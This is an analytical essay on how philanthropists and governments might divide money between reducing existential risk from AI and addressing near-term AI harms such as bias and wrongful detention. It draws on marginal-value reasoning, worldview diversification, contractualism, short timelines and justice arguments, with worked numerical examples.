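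American states enacted 144 AI laws in 2025, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. Only California and New York passed laws that year on the safety of the most advanced models. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that also requires yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still covered only these three states. By contrast, states passed 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

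These totals also depend on definitions. Brennen counts 159 AI laws for 2025, 15 more than MultiState does. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides AI's harms into six categories but warns that they overlap. A company that uses AI to charge each customer a different price may be invading customers' privacy, overcharging them and discriminating by race.

### Equal value at the margin

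Someone who wants to do as much good as possible should move money from wherever the last dollar does the least good to wherever the next dollar would do the most, and stop when the two are equal. How much good the next dollar does depends on the size of the problem, how easy it is to make progress on the problem with more money (*tractability*), and how little money the problem already gets (*neglect*).

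Suppose that eliminating existential risk from AI would do 1,000 units of good and eliminating near-term harms would do 10. Based on the spending totals above, a 1% increase would cost $18.5 million for AI safety and $1 million for near-term harms. If these increases solved 0.001% of the existential problem and 0.1% of the near-term one, each would do 0.01 units of good. Near-term work would then do 18.5 times as much good per dollar, although the problem is a hundred times smaller.

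If a 1% increase in funding solves 0.1% of either problem, AI safety does 5.4 times as much good per dollar. This ratio depends heavily on tractability, which nobody has reliably measured for AI safety.

Neglect is easier to measure and is changing quickly. A common assumption, which economists call *logarithmic returns*, is that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. Under this assumption, a dollar's effect is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. AI safety funding is set to more than triple in 2026, so the next dollar would do less than a third as much good as a year earlier, unless the problem has become more important or more tractable.

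Coefficient Giving thinks the case for spending has grown stronger, because transformative AI may arrive sooner than many experts expected and because organisations need time to hire and plan, which makes money today worth more to them than money in two years. But it says that staff time limits its own work more than money does, and that the field has more promising projects than people to carry them out. This shortage makes an extra researcher more useful and an extra dollar less useful, so a donor and a graduate choosing a career could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

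In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord expects AI safety to be less neglected later, which is a reason to work on it now. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that philanthropists might soon be able to spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year, though only part of that would go to AI safety. If AI safety received $10 billion a year, a dollar would do less than a fifth as much good as at this year's level of funding, on the same assumption about returns.

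Counting laws is a poor way to measure neglect, because laws differ in how widely they apply. A deepfake law mostly protects people in one state, while the laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois all apply to the same few companies, whose models are sold everywhere. So although there are 67 new laws on deepfakes and only three on advanced models, a fourth law on advanced models would add little unless it required something new, as Illinois did with its audits.

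The rule can also fail when a project needs a minimum size to work. For example, three inspectors may be too few to audit any AI company, while 30 could audit them all. Suppose the good done by each of two projects is the square of the millions of dollars spent on it. Splitting $10 million equally produces 25 + 25 = 50 units of good, and the next dollar would do the same amount of good in either project. But the equal split is the worst way to divide the money, and spending it all on either project would produce 100 units.

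### Giving each outlook a share

Equalising marginal value requires a single estimate of how much each problem matters. People who can't settle on one may prefer *worldview diversification*, Open Philanthropy's term for dividing money among several outlooks and spending each share as that outlook's supporters think best.

Suppose a foundation has two teams, and returns are logarithmic on both problems. Both teams give near-term harms a weight of 5, but the worried team gives existential risk a weight of 9 and the sceptical team gives it 1. The director thinks each team has a 50% chance of being right.

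The director could average the weights and then divide the money. The average weight for existential risk is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, the same as for near-term harms. With logarithmic returns, the best shares are proportional to the weights, so existential risk gets 50% of the budget.

Alternatively, she could give each team half the money. The worried team would put 9/14 of its half, or 64%, into existential risk, and the sceptical team would put in 1/6 of its half, or 17%. Existential risk would then get about 40% of all the money.

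The gap arises because averaging gives the worried team more influence. That team's weights add up to 14 and the sceptical team's to 6, so the worried team thinks more is at stake overall. Averaging the weights has the same result as giving the worried team 70% of the money and the sceptical team 30%:

0.7 × 64% + 0.3 × 17% = 50%

Averaging is the better method if the teams disagree only about facts. If they share values but one thinks a catastrophe is likely and the other doesn't, the averaged weight is the expected value, and dividing the budget equally between the teams wastes some of the money. The waste is small here. Spending 40% of the budget on existential risk is about as bad, by the averaged weights, as losing 2% of it.

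If the teams disagree about morality, for instance about how much future generations matter, their weights may not be on the same scale. The example assumed that both teams care equally about near-term harms. Suppose instead that both give existential risk a weight of 9, and that each team keeps the same ratio between its two weights. The worried team then gives near-term harms 5 and the sceptical team gives them 45, for an average of 25. Existential risk now gets 9/34 of the budget, or 26%, although neither team has changed how it would spend the money. Under the other method it still gets 40%.

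Averaging can also let an unlikely view determine nearly the whole budget. Suppose the director assigns a 1% probability to a view that gives existential risk a weight of 9,999, and a 99% probability to the sceptical view. The average weight is about 101, so existential risk gets 95% of the budget. If the director instead divides the budget between the views in proportion to their probabilities, and spends each share as that view recommends, existential risk gets about 17%. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) makes this objection to the most influential method of averaging across moral theories, which lets any theory with high enough stakes dominate a decision.

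Giving each outlook a share avoids this, but someone has to decide what counts as an outlook. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) has an example in which moral theories vote on whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Each theory has a voting budget equal to its probability, and a vote uses up the square of its strength. Utilitarianism, with 60%, can cast a vote of 0.77 for diverting the trolley, which beats the 0.63 that a rule-based ethics with 40% can cast against it. But if the 40% is split equally between two versions of the rule-based ethics, each can cast a vote of 0.45. Their combined 0.89 beats utilitarianism's 0.77, so the trolley is not diverted.

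Splitting a team makes no difference if money follows probability, because the two halves together have the same budget as the whole. But it matters if every team gets an equal share. If the sceptical team divided into separate teams for bias, privacy and jobs, the sceptics would control three quarters of the money instead of half, and existential risk would get 29%.

The teams could also bargain. Suppose a coin toss decides which one controls the whole budget if they can't agree. Both would rather compromise than take that gamble. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the compromise that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Here that means spending about 39% on existential risk, close to the result of giving each team half. Multiplying all of one team's weights by a thousand would not change the bargain, so a team gains nothing by exaggerating the stakes.

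Funders divide money between outlooks less tidily than such rules suggest. Coefficient Giving is setting aside $175 million in 2026 for opportunities that GiveWell recommends, mostly in global health. This money helps people alive today but doesn't address harms from AI. An outlook that puts present people first doesn't automatically favour work on AI's near-term harms, because a dollar spent on malaria may prevent more harm.

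The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly supports work on existential risk from AI, divided its main 2026 round into Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. Manifund reports that the fund expected the Freedom track to distribute $2 million to $4 million. That track ended up with $31.2 million, compared with $8.0 million for Fairness. Separate tracks guarantee each outlook a particular share only if the funders fix the shares in advance.

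Buchak's argument about caution is a separate reason to split a budget, and it applies even when everyone agrees on the weights.

### Comparing the claims of individuals

Both of these rules add up benefits to different people, but *contractualism*, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, does not. It holds that an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of how it affects them personally, and their objections are compared one at a time. A hundred people with headaches can't outweigh one person who will die, because no single headache is as bad as a death.

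Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, applies this to small risks. A hundred million people each have a 0.005% chance of developing a fatal disease, and a cheap pill would protect them all. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment would almost certainly cure him. There is only enough money for one. The pill would save 5,000 lives on average, but it would raise each person's chance of survival by only 0.005 percentage points, so Arthur's claim is far stronger than any of theirs.

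That comparison is *ex ante*, meaning that it is based on each person's prospects beforehand. An *ex post* comparison is based on the claims of the people who would actually be harmed, whoever they turn out to be. If the risks are independent, about 5,000 people will die without the pill. Their claims together justify giving it, since contractualists can choose to save more people when individual claims are equally strong.

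But people's risks of dying in a catastrophe are not independent, because either everyone dies or nobody does. If the disease worked like that, the pill would almost certainly save nobody. Each of the 100 million people would have a claim against withholding it, discounted by 99.995%. Curran concludes that under both versions of contractualism, helping people like Arthur usually takes priority over work on catastrophic risk.

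The obvious objection to contractualism is that governments ought to protect people from natural disasters. Curran imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing a city's 10 million inhabitants, and a sick man, Donald, in another city. Contractualism seems to require treating Donald instead of protecting the city, which few people would accept.

Curran replies that governments should judge disaster protection measures together, as a programme. A country that prepares for many floods, earthquakes and eruptions will almost certainly save lives eventually, even if most individual measures never do. She thinks this reply doesn't extend to catastrophic risks in the far future, because each measure changes the odds so little that no practical number of them would make success likely. She admits that the reply has gaps. For instance, it doesn't clearly justify a programme with only a 70% chance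 of saving anyone, and a successful programme could include useless measures.

The rules differ clearly when applied to AI. Suppose one policy lowers everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and another spares 10,000 people a year of wrongful detention that they would otherwise certainly suffer. With 8 billion people alive, the first policy saves 8 million lives on average. Expected value would favor the second only if a year of wrongful detention were more than 800 times as bad as death.

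A contractualist compares what is at stake for one person on each side. For someone with 40 years left to live, avoiding a 0.1% chance of imminent death adds about two weeks of life expectancy. A year in prison is much worse than losing two weeks, so the contractualist gives priority to the detainees.

Some near-term harms would be too small to take priority over reducing existential risk. American agencies value a life at $10 million. At that figure, reducing everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 per person. An unfair fee of $500 could not outweigh that, however many people had to pay it.

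The result also depends on knowing who the 10,000 victims are. Suppose faulty software will wrongly detain 10,000 of the 10 million people whose cases it scores, and nobody can say which ones. Each then faces a 0.1% chance of a year's detention, while the catastrophe policy spares everyone a 0.1% chance of death. The ex ante version now favors the catastrophe policy, but the ex post version still favors protecting the detainees, because about 10,000 people will certainly be detained. Many of AI's near-term harms have this form, so the ex ante version supports prioritizing them less than it may seem to.

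Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* argues that contractualism favours the Against Malaria Foundation over work on existential risk. A commenter disputes this by imagining Mary, who has a rare fatal disease that would cost $1 billion to cure. The cure would cost each American about $3, and no one's loss of $3 is as serious as Mary's death. Yet at the $4,500 per life that Mogensen cites, the same money spent on bed nets would save about 220,000 children.

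This is a strong objection to ex ante contractualism, because a net reduces each child's risk only slightly. It is weaker against the ex post version, since the nets will almost certainly save many children and each of them has as strong a claim as Mary.

Other philosophers allow many smaller claims to outweigh a larger one if each is serious enough to be comparable with it. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran argues that this view doesn't justify most work for the far future either, because each future person's claim is too weak to be comparable. Curran likewise takes such work to conflict with doubts about adding up benefits in general, not only with Scanlon's theory.

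People who lived in the past may have claims too. *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, by Kaczmarek and Beard, argues that if someone makes a great sacrifice so that others can achieve something, failing to pursue it wrongs that person. Extinction would waste many such sacrifices. But people have also made great sacrifices for equal rights, so the same argument supports correcting software that discriminates.

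### How short timelines change the comparison

Curran's argument is about people in the very far future, whose prospects we can hardly affect. If AI killed everyone within five years, nearly all the victims would be people already alive, and their claims don't depend on any view about future generations.

An earlier catastrophe would also cost each of them more years of life. The table shows what a reduction in risk is worth to someone who would otherwise live another 40 years:

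| Catastrophe arrives in | Years of life lost | Worth of a cut of 0.1 percentage points | Worth of a cut of 5 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 35 | 13 days | 21 months |
| 20 years | 20 | 7 days | 12 months |
| 35 years | 5 | 2 days | 3 months |

Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points never outweighs a year's wrongful detention, but cutting it by five points does if the catastrophe is five years away, even when we compare only one person with another. Someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate that the risk is more than 10% within a decade, and thinks a pause in AI development could halve it, should therefore expect contractualism to support a pause over sparing the 10,000 detainees.

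Short timelines do not strengthen the case for a small research grant in the same way. A grant that lowers the risk by one in a million is worth about 18 minutes of life to each person, even if the catastrophe is only five years away. Curran's reply about programmes might apply if thousands of such grants together could lower the risk by several percentage points. But unlike floods and earthquakes, AI catastrophe is a single danger that might strike once, so even a good programme could be almost certain to save lives only if the catastrophe were almost certain to happen without it.

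Less time also means less opportunity to reduce the risk. A five-point cut might be achievable over 20 years of research but impossible in two, in which case a shorter timeline would weaken the claims of the people at risk.

### The justice argument

Some critics are concerned less with the size of the numbers than with who bears the harm. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues summarise their 2024 paper. Besides making the distraction claim, they argue that fairness requires attention to the people whom AI harms now. They think the first ethical priority should be to ensure that people alive today can lead minimally good lives. They also want to reduce inequalities of wealth and power, and to have the communities that AI harms help design the remedies.

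Silva gives evidence that AI safety research pays little attention to such communities. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities in its abstract, while 77 ethics papers did. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the study classified most research on social bias as ethics. But several papers found that safety measures, such as toxic-language filters, can harm speakers of African American English, and even these described the harm as an ethics problem.

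The neglect extends to companies' safety plans. Silva notes that most of these plans, except NVIDIA's and Cohere's, require action when a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks or could escape control, but not when it discriminates on a large scale. Silva concludes that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. That goes too far, because extinction would be more severe than any other harm, whoever suffered it.

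One version of the justice argument gives extra weight to benefits for badly off people. This supports near-term work less than it seems to, because a catastrophe would kill badly off people too. Suppose 700 million of the world's 8 billion people are extremely poor. Lowering everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would save 700,000 of them on average, which is 70 lives for each of the 10,000 people the other policy would spare a year's detention.

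A better version distinguishes wronging people from failing to help them. A court that uses biased software is itself treating defendants unjustly. It must stop even if the money for a repair could do more good elsewhere, just as a hospital may not steal from one patient to treat two others. Whoever causes a present harm therefore has a strong duty to correct it, which an unconnected donor doesn't share.

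The same reasoning can be used to condemn companies that take existential risks. If Hubinger is right, they are exposing billions of people to a serious chance of death without their consent, and those in poor countries may get few of the benefits. Jecker and colleagues want ethicists to begin with the concentrated power of large technology companies, which is a reason for complaint in both cases.

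Justice may also require a different division of attention within near-term harms. Brennen reports that broad legislation against algorithmic discrimination almost completely collapsed in 2026, and that Colorado greatly narrowed its landmark 2024 law. Meanwhile, laws on companion chatbots, consumer protection and data centres multiplied. President Trump's December 2025 executive order had threatened action against state AI laws but exempted those on child safety and data centres. Worries about extinction are therefore not the only explanation for why protection against bias is lacking, and perhaps not the main one.

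### One person's choice and society's portfolio

Society can balance its work on AI without each person dividing their own effort. Ord distinguishes an individual's plans from the whole community's portfolio of work, which should cover both early and late arrival of transformative AI. The same distinction applies to existential risk and near-term harms.

Suppose a lawyer can do 6 units of good a year on discrimination or 2 on AI safety, while a security engineer can do 3 on discrimination or 8 on safety. Together they do 9.5 units if both split their time equally, but 14 if the lawyer works only on discrimination and the engineer only on safety. An organisation's duties matter as well as its skills, so a court should repair its own software even if society as a whole already spends too much on near-term harms.

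A small donor should also consider where everyone else is giving. If 40% of society's money ought to go to near-term harms and only 10% does, the next dollar should go entirely to near-term harms. But if every donor notices the same shortage and reacts at once, they will overshoot, so it helps if donors announce their plans.

Very large funders can't treat the rest of the portfolio as fixed. Coefficient Giving accounted for about three quarters of the AI safety funding in Manifund's 2025 figures. When it triples its budget, it changes how much good everyone else's next dollar can do. A government is in a similar position, and it also decides how to use legislative time, which donors can't buy.

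Funders who disagree about the right portfolio may cancel out each other's work. Suppose the worried and sceptical teams are separate foundations with equal budgets. Earlier, each spent its half as if there were no other money. If each now considers what the other will do, the worried foundation gives everything to existential risk, because it wants 64% of all the money to go there. The sceptical foundation wants only 17% to go there, so it gives everything to near-term harms, and existential risk gets 50% of the total.

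If the worried foundation has 80% of the money, it gets exactly the division it wants. As long as it still has money in near-term harms, it can offset each dollar the sceptical foundation adds there by moving one of its own to existential risk, so the sceptical foundation's grants don't change the overall division. The sceptical foundation would do better to agree on shares with the worried foundation beforehand, or to pay for something other than grants, such as research that might change the worried foundation's mind.
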